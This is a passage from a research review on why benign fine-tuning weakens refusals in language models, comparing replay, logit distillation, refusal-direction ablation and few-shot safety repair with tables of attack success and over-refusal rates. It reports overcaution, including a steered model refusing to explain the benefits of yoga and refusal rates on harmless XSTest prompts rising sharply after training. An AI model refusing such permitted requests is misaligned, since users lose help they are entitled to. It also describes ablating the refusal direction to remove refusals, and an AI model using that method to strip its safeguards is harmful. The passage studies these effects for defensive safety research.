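Zhang and colleagues' selection method looks for refusals that the model lacks. For a request $x$, it compares the dataset's safe answer with the answer that the model itself gives:

$$\text{score}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}}).$$

$R$ measures, on average over all layers, how much closer the hidden states are to those of typical refusals than to those of typical compliance. A high score means the safe answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own answer.

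A simpler experiment supports this choice. The researchers split harmful requests into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Fine-tuning with the hard requests gave lower attack success rates than the easy ones in all three models. If mixing worked only by rehearsing old refusals, the easy requests should have worked at least as well. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from teaching the model to refuse requests it used to answer.

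Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared kinds of safety example from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dataset. The dataset contains refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, and ordinary help. When they added 50 examples of one kind at a time to Alpaca, refusals of harmful requests gave the best protection. They then used 20,000 Alpaca examples as the task data and compared adding such refusals, drawn evenly from different categories of harm, with adding random examples from the whole dataset. They tested the models on harmful prompts altered to get past refusals.

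| Safety examples added | Relative to task data | ASR, random examples | ASR, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety data the rate was about 58%. As the forgetting account predicts, most of the gain came in the first 1–2%, with little after that. Selection helped most at 150 examples and made less than a point of difference at 500 or more. Over-refusal on XSTest kept rising with the number of examples, so the later additions caused more needless refusals for very little extra safety.

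This curve probably measures how well the examples taught the model to refuse, not how well they prevented forgetting, despite the paper's title. Pham and colleagues seem to have started from the base version of Llama 2, which had few refusals to lose. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on Alpaca with 50 random safety examples. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the base version scored 2.09 and the instruction-tuned version 1.28. The gap suggests that some of the earlier safety training survived, but the 50 examples may have both preserved old refusals and taught new ones.

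## Whether replay preserves old refusals or teaches new ones

Replay's success supports the forgetting account only if replay preserves refusals the model already had. Training on refusals makes almost any model refuse more, even one with no earlier safety training to forget. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, for example, started with base models that had no such training. After LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, the researchers read its replies to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to the same instructions made its replies much less harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, it was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest.

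A low attack success rate (ASR) after replay could mean that old refusals survived or that the model learned new ones. Comparing it with the original model's ASR helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a model answers half of harmful requests before fine-tuning. If replay only preserves its behavior, it should still answer about half afterwards. An ASR close to zero would mean that it had learned to refuse requests it used to answer.

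### Two ways to use the same 500 examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran this comparison on the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, which answers about half of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B, which answers very few. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on three tasks in a row: writing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the same 500 safety examples accompanied every task. The loss was

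$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_r),\,y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x_r),\,z_r\big).$$

Here $x_r$ is a request from the safety examples, $y_r$ is its written answer, and $f_\theta$ gives the current model's logits. The target $z_r$ holds the original model's logits for the same request and answer. CE (cross-entropy) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and MSE is the mean squared difference. Setting $\beta$ to 1 turns on supervised replay, which trains the model to produce the written answers. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 turns on logit distillation, and each can be on or off, which gives four combinations.

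At the start of training, the model still matches its original logits, so the distillation loss and its gradient are both zero. They grow only as task training moves the logits away from their original values. The supervised gradient would be zero only if the model already gave the written answer with certainty. Suppose the original model begins a refusal of some request with a probability of 60%. Distillation pushes that probability back towards 60% whenever task training raises or lowers it, while supervised replay keeps pushing it towards 100%.

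The table gives averages over three orders of the tasks. Over-refusal is the rate on the hard part of OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks only, matched control | 71.2% | 4.9% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
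| Logit distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The matched control rules out changes in the training procedure as the explanation for replay's effect. Adding 500 examples raises the number of weight updates per task from 936 to 1,032 and changes how examples are batched. In the control, the safety examples kept their places in the batches but were excluded from the loss. ASR moved by at most 3.3 points, far less than the gaps between plain training and either kind of replay.

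### Preservation in one case, new learning in the other

Plain training weakened all kinds of refusals, including unnecessary ones. Llama's over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, a relative drop of about 85%, while the share of harmful requests that drew no harmful answer fell by only about a third. This pattern is expected if fine-tuning lowers the refusal margin by a similar amount on all prompts, because harmless prompts that look dangerous probably start with smaller margins. It fits less well with the model losing its ability to recognise harm, because that loss would not explain why it stopped refusing harmless requests.

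Distillation preserved each model's original behavior, including its flaws. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Neither model became much safer, so distillation can't have worked mainly by teaching new refusals. Mistral's average code score rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1 under plain training and all three kinds of replay, so distillation didn't work by blocking the new tasks either.

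Mistral's ASR fell only slightly, from 52.1% to 46.7%, possibly because of the choice of examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Distillation therefore rehearsed only behavior that Mistral already got right.

Supervised replay used the same requests but also taught Mistral many new refusals. It lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points compared with plain training. Returning the model to its starting point would account for only 17.5 of those points, or about a quarter. The rest came from refusing requests that the original model answered, even though the safety examples contained only requests it already refused. Training on refusals from another source evidently made Mistral refuse far more widely.

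On Llama, ASR alone would not have revealed the new refusals. The original ASR was so low that 1.2% looks like successful preservation, and over-refusal on OR-Bench had little room to rise. But on XSTest, Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 4.8% originally, 24.9% after supervised replay, and 4.5% after distillation. So a low ASR in a model that was already safe is weak evidence that replay preserved its old refusals, unless over-refusal also stayed at its original level.

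The same reasoning helps explain why distillation gave an ASR of 0.5–0.7% in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues. They had just safety-trained their model, so the logits they stored came from a safe teacher. Mistral's logits came from a model that often complied with harmful requests, and distillation reproduced that behavior too. The method's effect on safety therefore depends on how safe the copied model is.

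Combining supervised replay with distillation gave an intermediate result on Mistral. On Llama, adding distillation to supervised replay cut over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5% and left ASR almost unchanged. In two task orders on Mistral, changing the mix of examples from 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests to 250 of each lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by 1 to 6 points.

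The forgetting account can explain why distillation preserves refusals, but so can its rivals. Keeping the model's outputs the same would stop fine-tuning from overwriting refusals or hiding them, and it would also counteract training that teaches the model to comply. Learning without forgetting protects refusals without any safety data, and averaging the weights during training also limits a model's drift without teaching it new refusals.

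If forgetting explains the safety loss, replay should also protect kinds of refusal absent from the replayed examples. Distillation did preserve refusals on other collections of harmful requests. On AdvBench, Mistral's attack success rate was 35.8% originally, 66.3% after plain training and 30.3% after distillation. But these collections cover many of the same harms as the safety examples. A proper test would leave whole categories, such as fraud, out of the replayed data and measure refusals in those categories.

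### The effect of task order

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also repeated plain training with the three tasks in every order. The table shows Llama's ASR, which started at 5.8%, after each task.

| Order of tasks | After first task | After second task | After third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
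| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Fine-tuning on science questions raised the attack success rate by less than 5 points when it was the first task and by 13 to 22 points when it was the last. The damage a dataset does therefore depends partly on when the model is trained on it. The earlier tasks may have lowered many refusal margins without pushing them below zero, so that a small further drop could turn refusals into answers.

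*SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a similar cumulative loss of safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and then 43.6 over three successive adaptations to new domains. Repeated training on one type of task can also reduce safety. Three rounds of training on different code examples, 5,000 in total, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

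Some tasks reversed part of the damage. Code training lowered Llama's ASR from 38.8% to 24.6% when it followed training on summaries and science questions, and lowered Mistral's from 72.9% to 57.9% when it followed training on science questions and summaries. The code examples contained no refusals, so if the models did start refusing again, earlier training can't have erased their refusals completely. However, a model just trained on code might also answer some harmful requests with useless code, which the judge would count as safe. ASR can't distinguish between these explanations, but a count of explicit refusals could.

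With both replay signals in use, order had little effect on the final attack success rate, which stayed between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama and between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral across the six orders.

### Keeping the refusal direction

Measurements inside the model give another way to compare old refusals with new ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's hidden states over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts and took the difference:

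$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

To test whether refusals depend on this direction, they removed it from every hidden state. If $\hat r$ is the direction rescaled to length 1, this operation, called ablation, is

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if $\hat r = (1, 0)$, ablation turns the hidden state $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the information could be dangerous. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the ablation on more recent checkpoints. Refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

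If refusals depend on one direction, protecting it during fine-tuning should protect safety. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that the direction drifted during benign fine-tuning in all three models they studied, most sharply in the first epoch. They added a penalty for changes in how far each hidden state extends along the original direction. The penalty lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 61.2% to 28.8%, but Llama-3's only from 71.3% to 62.7%. A stronger penalty early in training lowered the rates to 20.5% for Llama-2 and 37.9% for Llama-3. They concluded that drift is one of the causes of safety loss.

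Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the cosine between the refusal direction before and after each kind of training, where 1 means the direction didn't change. They also ablated each trained model's own direction and measured what share of its refusals to 60 harmful prompts disappeared.

| Training | Mistral cosine | Mistral refusals removed | Llama cosine | Llama refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
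| None (original model) | 1.000 | 42% | 1.000 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | −29% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 19% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Logit distillation | 0.976 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Both | 0.960 | 30% | 0.992 | 54% |

The negative value means refusals increased after ablation, but Mistral refused only 15% of the prompts after plain training, so there were few refusals to measure.

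How much the direction rotated did not predict safety. On Mistral, plain training and supervised replay rotated it by almost the same amount, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 69.6% after plain training and 1.0% after supervised replay. Distillation alone and distillation combined with supervised replay both kept the direction nearly fixed, with ASRs of 46.7% and 7.1%, respectively.

This is consistent with the benefits that Du and colleagues found, because their models started out fairly safe. Llama-2 and Llama-3 both had an initial ASR of about 6%, so a penalty that kept them close to their original state also kept them safer. A model like Mistral that stays close to its original state will continue to answer many harmful requests.

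The ablation results on Llama are some of the best evidence that supervised replay builds new refusals. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay, although that model had refused every test prompt before ablation. The gap was nearly the same in three repeated runs of one task order. After plain training, the remaining refusals depended on the direction about as much as the original model's did, which fits the view that fine-tuning leaves the old mechanism in place but fewer requests trigger it.

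The contrast is weaker on Mistral, and the method could miss part of the old mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted the direction at one fixed layer in each model, so refusals after supervised replay might depend on another layer or on several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found that they share a large common component but aren't identical. With the safety direction ablated, models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that they decline for reasons other than safety, such as incomplete questions.

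### Replaying the model's own answers

Supervised replay usually teaches answers written by another model or by people. A closer approximation to rehearsal is to have the model generate its own safety data before fine-tuning, as Fang and colleagues did with their GR-SAP method. In principle, training on self-generated answers shares a useful property with distillation. If $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, the average gradient over its own answers is

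$$\sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Training on a sampled answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, but over many samples these effects cancel out until the task training changes the model. With a limited number of samples, they cancel only approximately.

Fang and colleagues argue that the generated data can stand in for the original safety data. If $p$ is the distribution of the original data and $q$ that of the generated data, the gap between them is a sum of two parts:

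$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{requests}}, q_{\text{requests}}) + \sum_x p_{\text{requests}}(x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x), P_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The first part compares the original requests with the generated ones. The second compares the original answers with those the model now gives, averaged over the original requests. The paper argues that both parts are small because the model can generate requests similar to the original ones and its safety training taught it to give the original answers.

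To obtain the requests, the researchers told the model that it had refused a request in a given area of harm and asked it to repeat that request. They also wrote the start of its reply so that it would continue by stating a request. They then removed near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable. Because OLMo 2's safety data are public, they could compare the generated data with the originals directly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.455 against the originals and the answers 0.646, compared with averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for three public safety datasets. The generated data therefore match the originals better than the public datasets do, but a score of 0.455 hardly shows that the difference in requests is negligible.

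The assumption about answers is also doubtful for a model whose safety training only partly worked. Mistral gave harmful replies to 37% of the test requests before any fine-tuning. GR-SAP therefore uses a separate classifier to find unsafe replies, then tells the model that the request is harmful and asks it to refuse. The table shows average rates of harmful replies over five tasks, with generated data making up 10% of the training mixture.

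| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% |

All four models ended up safer than they started, and Mistral much safer, so the full method can't be pure rehearsal. The rewritten replies teach the model to refuse requests it used to answer, and the zero-gradient argument doesn't apply to those replies.

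The version with unedited replies is a better test of preservation, and its results are mixed. OLMo 2 ended with an ASR of 0.55%, close to its original 0.60%. Llama got almost no protection, and its small gain was within the variation between runs. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, by contrast, distillation kept Llama close to its original ASR.

This may be partly because logits record the model's probability for every possible next token, while a sampled reply records only one outcome. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, one sample in five will train it to comply. The distillation experiment also left out harmful requests that the original model answered, whereas Llama's raw replies included some compliance. Deleting the unsafe replies closed less than half of the gap to Llama's original rate, so compliance in the replayed data seems to explain only part of the failure.

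## How quickly lost refusals can be relearned

If refusals survive fine-tuning in some form, a model should need less training to relearn them than it needed the first time. Savings measure the difference:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{first}} - N_{\text{again}}}{N_{\text{first}}}$$

$N_{\text{first}}$ is the number of examples or training steps a model needs to reach a chosen refusal rate if it has never learned to refuse. $N_{\text{again}}$ is the number a model needs to reach the same rate if it learned to refuse and then lost the ability.

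Suppose a model recovers its refusals after ten examples. The savings this represents depend on how many examples a model with no refusal training would need. If it would need 200, savings are (200 − 10)/200 = 95%, and much of the earlier learning has probably survived. If it would need only 12, savings are 17%, and the earlier training made little difference. If it would need 8, savings are −25%, and the model's training history made recovery slower.

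Both counts should use the same training recipe and threshold. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of forgotten languages in speech models, measures accuracy every 100 steps and interpolates to find when each model crosses the threshold. Researchers who restore refusals usually choose the number of examples in advance and report the resulting attack success rate (ASR), which gives only an upper limit on $N_{\text{again}}$.

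### When fast relearning means little

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small Qwen model some invented facts, let it partly forget them while it learned about 3,000 others, and then taught them again. For comparison, the model also learned facts whose name and answer it had already seen, but never the connection between them. It relearned the old facts faster than it learned these in all three training runs. However, an entirely new fact took a median of only 3.7 to 4.0 steps, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 steps, or 18%.

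Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that savings can even be negative. They trained small Transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but their internal representations of those rules lasted far longer.

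When training on the full grammar resumed during that period, the models relearned the three higher levels faster than an untrained network learned them. They relearned the lowest level more slowly, because an untrained network learns it in very few steps and the fine-tuned models first had to undo the suppression. Relearning took longer after more fine-tuning, even while the internal representations were intact, because fine-tuning kept making the missing rules less probable.

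The relearning test used only one random seed, but it shows why relearning speed is hard to interpret. Slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill is gone, and a model may relearn a skill quickly only because it is easy. Refusing could well be easy, since a model can get a low attack success rate (ASR) by starting most of its replies with the same few words.

### Recovery with ten to fifty refusals

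Zheng and colleagues removed the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on ten examples. To restore them, the researchers paired ten harmful instructions with refusals written by the original model. Training on these pairs for ten epochs raised the safety score on AdvBench from 0% to about 99%. This isn't very surprising, since ten examples had been enough to remove the refusals. The refusals may also have been easier to relearn because the original model had written them.

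*When Safety Routing Breaks* has a more relevant test, because its models lost safety through training on ordinary instructions. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten refusals brought the attack success rate down to 0%, and after 5,000 benign examples, 50 refusals were enough for recovery. With the paper's batch sizes, training on the 50 refusals took about 35 weight updates, compared with 1,250 for the fine-tuning it reversed, and used a lower learning rate.

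These models had previously been trained on either 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals. Neither number measures $N_{\text{first}}$, because the researchers chose the sizes in advance without looking for the smallest number that would work, and the models they started from already refused more than 90% of harmful requests. If these numbers were used as $N_{\text{first}}$ anyway, a ten-example recovery would mean savings of 96% or 99.9%.

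The repair restored refusals but didn't return the models to their original state. Fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples had cut one Llama version's score on the MMLU exam from 66.5% to 30.6%, and after training on the 50 refusals its score was still only 32.7%. This suggests that a model can relearn refusals while its other abilities remain impaired, although a little training on exam questions might also have restored the exam score.

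### Recovery with a single refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of examples to one. They trained the model for ten epochs on a question about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 330 harmful requests before and after this repair, for three kinds of benign fine-tuning.

| Model | Original model | Database queries | Maths | Dialogue summaries |
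|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 18.5% → 0.0% | 7.6% → 0.0% | 30.9% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 45.2% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 27.0% → 9.7% | 14.5% → 9.1% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

Scores on the new tasks fell by at most 0.3 points. Training on database queries had moved GPT-4.1 from 0% to 12.4%, and ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, were enough to bring it back to 0%.

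In all nine cases in the table, the repaired model answered fewer harmful requests than the original. Restoring old behavior can't explain the additional refusals, which are clearest in Mistral. The example must have taught the models to refuse more widely, and it might have done the same to the original models.

The repair also used more information than one example contains, because the researchers chose the example from 256 candidates with a search that favoured those whose repaired model behaved like the original on harmful requests. But the choice mattered less than one might expect. In a Llama-2 model trained on 100 harmful examples, repairing with a refusal about malware lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 16.4%, and repairing with a refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%.

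To explain why so little data is enough, Zhang, He and colleagues examined the gradient from a single refusal. They split each weight matrix's gradient into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ (its singular values) and computed the share of the total in the strongest $k$:

$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The strongest 20 directions, out of thousands, accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient, depending on the model. The gradient has low rank partly because the example is short, and each token can add at most one direction to a matrix's gradient. The overlap between refusals is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from the average gradient over all 256 candidates. One refusal therefore changes the weights in much the same way as hundreds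 do, perhaps partly because refusals share much of their wording.

The researchers could also restore safety by adding only those 20 directions to the weights, but the result depended on the size of the correction. In a Llama-2 model that had trained on a mixture of database queries and harmful examples, the ASR stayed fairly high if they multiplied the correction by less than 0.8. If they multiplied it by more than 1.2, the model refused so many harmless requests that its performance on the task collapsed. One would expect this if the correction raised the refusal margin on all kinds of prompts.

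The paper's convergence theorem also limits what fast recovery can prove. Under its assumptions, the number of steps needed to bring the loss on refusals within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum is at most of order

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ is the effective number of important directions, $\ell$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the loss, and $L_0$ is how far the loss starts above its minimum. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the model ever refused, except through the values of these quantities.

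Suppose a model that has lost its refusals starts with a loss of 0.5, one that never had them starts with a loss of 2, and the target loss is 0.01 for both. The logarithms of starting loss divided by target loss are 3.9 and 5.3, so if the other terms are equal, the bound is only 26% lower for the first model. If low-rank gradients explain fast relearning, a model should therefore also learn refusals quickly the first time.

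### Teaching refusal for the first time

Even base models now refuse some harmful requests. On harmful questions from BeaverTails, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, measured refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B, all before instruction tuning. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports rates of 47.5% for a base Llama model, 29.5% for Ministral and 97.5% for Qwen on a different set of 200 requests. It suggests that developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or include safety examples. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model had an attack success rate of 44%, compared with 11% for one whose pretraining included safety measures.

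Yu and colleagues also found that switching off fewer than 1% of a base model's neurons removed nearly all of its refusals, while switching off random neurons had much less effect. Their search for these neurons rewarded compliance in the rest of the network, so it may exaggerate how separate the refusal mechanism is. But the result does show that a model can have a tendency to refuse before safety training starts. Even if fine-tuning erased everything a model had learned in safety training, training on ten refusals might quickly strengthen the tendency it had from pretraining.

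Older base models had less of this tendency. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a LLaMA model trained on Alpaca alone answered most malicious instructions. Adding just 100 safety examples to the training data, the smallest number tested, made it less harmful. Training on refusals of questions such as "How do I break into a house?" protected less well against direct instructions than training on refusals of instructions did.

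*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of AdvBench requests and Mistral-7B with 1%. These results nearly match the 99% safety score that Zheng and colleagues reported after recovery, although the two studies used different judges. Therefore, only the smaller number of examples used for recovery, not the high score, could be evidence that old refusals came back.

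Other results suggest that larger sets of safety examples improve safety further. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model trained on Alpaca gave unsafe replies to 2.75% of test requests after 600 safety examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. For reasoning models, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a much lower attack success rate with 1,000 safety examples than with 100.

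These studies show that a few hundred safety examples can teach a base model to refuse most harmful requests, at least on some tests. But none tried fewer than 100, so they give only an upper limit on $N_{\text{first}}$. If a base model needed all 256 of Kim and Kim's refusals, a ten-example recovery would mean savings of 96%. It might need far fewer, because their refusals competed with four times as many helpful answers, whereas the recovery experiments trained on refusals alone. If 20 refusals were enough when training on refusals alone, savings would be only 50%.

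None of the three recovery studies includes a control model without safety training. Researchers could fine-tune a base model on Alpaca, then train it on the same ten refusals as a safety-trained model that had lost its refusals after the same fine-tuning.

### How restored refusals compare with the originals

A model that has recovered its old refusal behavior should also return to its old over-refusal rate. The recovery studies measure success mainly by attack success rate, which doesn't measure over-refusal. Models that learn to refuse from a few hundred examples often refuse far too many harmless requests. Kim and Kim's Llama model answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, and their Mistral model answered 49%. When they removed the opening refusal from the training answers and kept only the explanation, these figures rose to 71% and 75%, with little change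 on AdvBench.

Adding ordinary examples also helps. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model stayed safe on all 16 test requests when the share of general data in its safety training was raised from 10% to 30%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, but by then the model had begun to fail some of the safety tests. A repair that uses only refusals has no ordinary examples to limit over-refusal, so a fair comparison with the original model needs to include harmless prompts.

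If training on a few refusals about one topic restores refusals on many others, this doesn't by itself show that the model had merely lost access to them, because new refusals also spread across topics. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The rate of unsafe replies in a broader set of harms fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Qwen3-8B already refused many harmful requests, so the training may have drawn on existing refusals, but it clearly didn't restore an earlier state.

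How much refusal returns also depends on the test. After Kim and Kim's training, the Llama model complied with 2% of requests in AdvBench, but 25% in HarmBench and 27% in SORRY-Bench. A convincing recovery would match the original model's pattern of refusals and answers across such tests, including on requests it used to answer.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes closer to this comparison. It measures the correlation between the original and restored models' losses on individual examples. After three steps of restoration in Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.996 on harmful prompts but only 0.460 on ordinary ones, up from 0.014 before the repair. The restored model ranked harmful examples almost exactly as the original did, but its behavior on ordinary prompts remained quite different. However, a correlation doesn't reflect shifts that affect all examples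 equally, and such a shift could change how often the model refuses.

Durability is another possible difference. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 256 extra refusals lowered the ASR of both released models to 0%, but this protection didn't last. After 100 benign examples, the versions with extra refusals were less safe than the released versions in all four comparisons:

| Model and benign data | Released version | With 256 extra refusals |
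|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% |

Refusals restored by a short repair may be equally fragile, but the researchers didn't fine-tune the repaired models again. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated rounds of damage and repair, though it used deliberately harmful training to cause the damage. It concludes that repair only partly reverses such damage and often makes the model slightly less useful.

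### Restoring refusals without training

If a model refuses after retraining, the retraining may have taught it to refuse again. Forcing the reply to begin with "I'm sorry" doesn't change the weights, so any refusal that follows must come from something already in the fine-tuned model.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested such a prefix on two Llama versions after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The prefix lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. It prevented 59% of the harmful answers in the first version and 96% in the second.

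A model can learn from pretraining alone that an apology is often followed by a refusal, so the effect doesn't by itself show that safety training survived. The difference between the versions is better evidence, because both started from the same released model and went through the same kind of benign fine-tuning. General knowledge about apologies can't easily explain why they differ. Training on the larger set of refusals probably caused some changes that fine-tuning didn't remove.

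But with the prefix, the model no longer has to decide whether to refuse, which is the decision it was getting wrong after fine-tuning. The result shows that the model can continue a refusal, but not that it can still tell when to begin one. The same prefix might make it refuse a harmless request. To find out, researchers would need to try the prefix on harmless prompts and on a base model with no safety training.

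Another way to restore refusals without new refusal training is to remove part of the weight change from fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a repair that filters out the part that looks like random noise, using no safety data. It reports that refusals recovered in Llama models, which suggests that some of the damage can be separated from what the model learned about the new task. Unlike the prefix, this method partly reverses fine-tuning, so it can't show that the refusals were still intact in the fine-tuned weights.

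If a prefix failed to bring back refusals, that wouldn't prove they were gone either. When Luo and colleagues prompted their fine-tuned networks with sequences containing the missing grammar rules, the networks still rarely used those rules in their output. But they could correctly interpret the same rules in the prompt, and they lost that ability only after much longer fine-tuning.

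## How safety loss varies with the amount and strength of fine-tuning

If interference overwrites refusals, a model should lose more of them the further fine-tuning moves its weights. Researchers rarely control that distance directly. They change the number of examples, the learning rate, the batch size or the number of epochs, each of which alters several things at once.

### Ways to measure the dose

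One pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples takes about 390 weight updates, or steps, at a batch size of 128 and about 3,100 at a batch size of 16. Changing only the batch size from 128 to 16 therefore also increases the number of training steps eightfold.

AdamW, a common training method, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. Over $N$ steps, a weight moves about $\eta N$ if every step goes the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{N}$ if the steps go in random directions and mostly cancel. So eight times as many steps can move the weights from 2.8 to 8 times as far.

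The number of examples also doesn't account for their length. In the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, 5,000 maths problems reduced safety far more than 5,000 sentiment examples, but a worked solution is much longer than a sentiment label. Longer answers don't necessarily cause larger updates, though, because training usually averages the loss over tokens.

The three accounts differ in what they predict for each kind of dose:

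| Change in training | Forgetting account | Loss-of-access account | Content account |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples or tokens | More loss if they move the weights further | Fast early loss, then slow erosion | Depends on what the added answers teach |
| More steps or epochs | More loss until the model has learned the new task | Fast early loss, then a plateau or recovery | More loss until the model readily gives the target answers |
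| Higher learning rate, or smaller batches | More loss | Faster loss | More loss, but the same datasets remain the most harmful |
| Greater distance in weight space | More loss, at least along a given direction | Depends on movement along the shared shift | Depends mainly on direction |

All three explanations predict more damage at a higher learning rate, so observing this can't distinguish between them. Comparing datasets and tracking how the damage changes over time are more informative.

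### Gentler training on the same data

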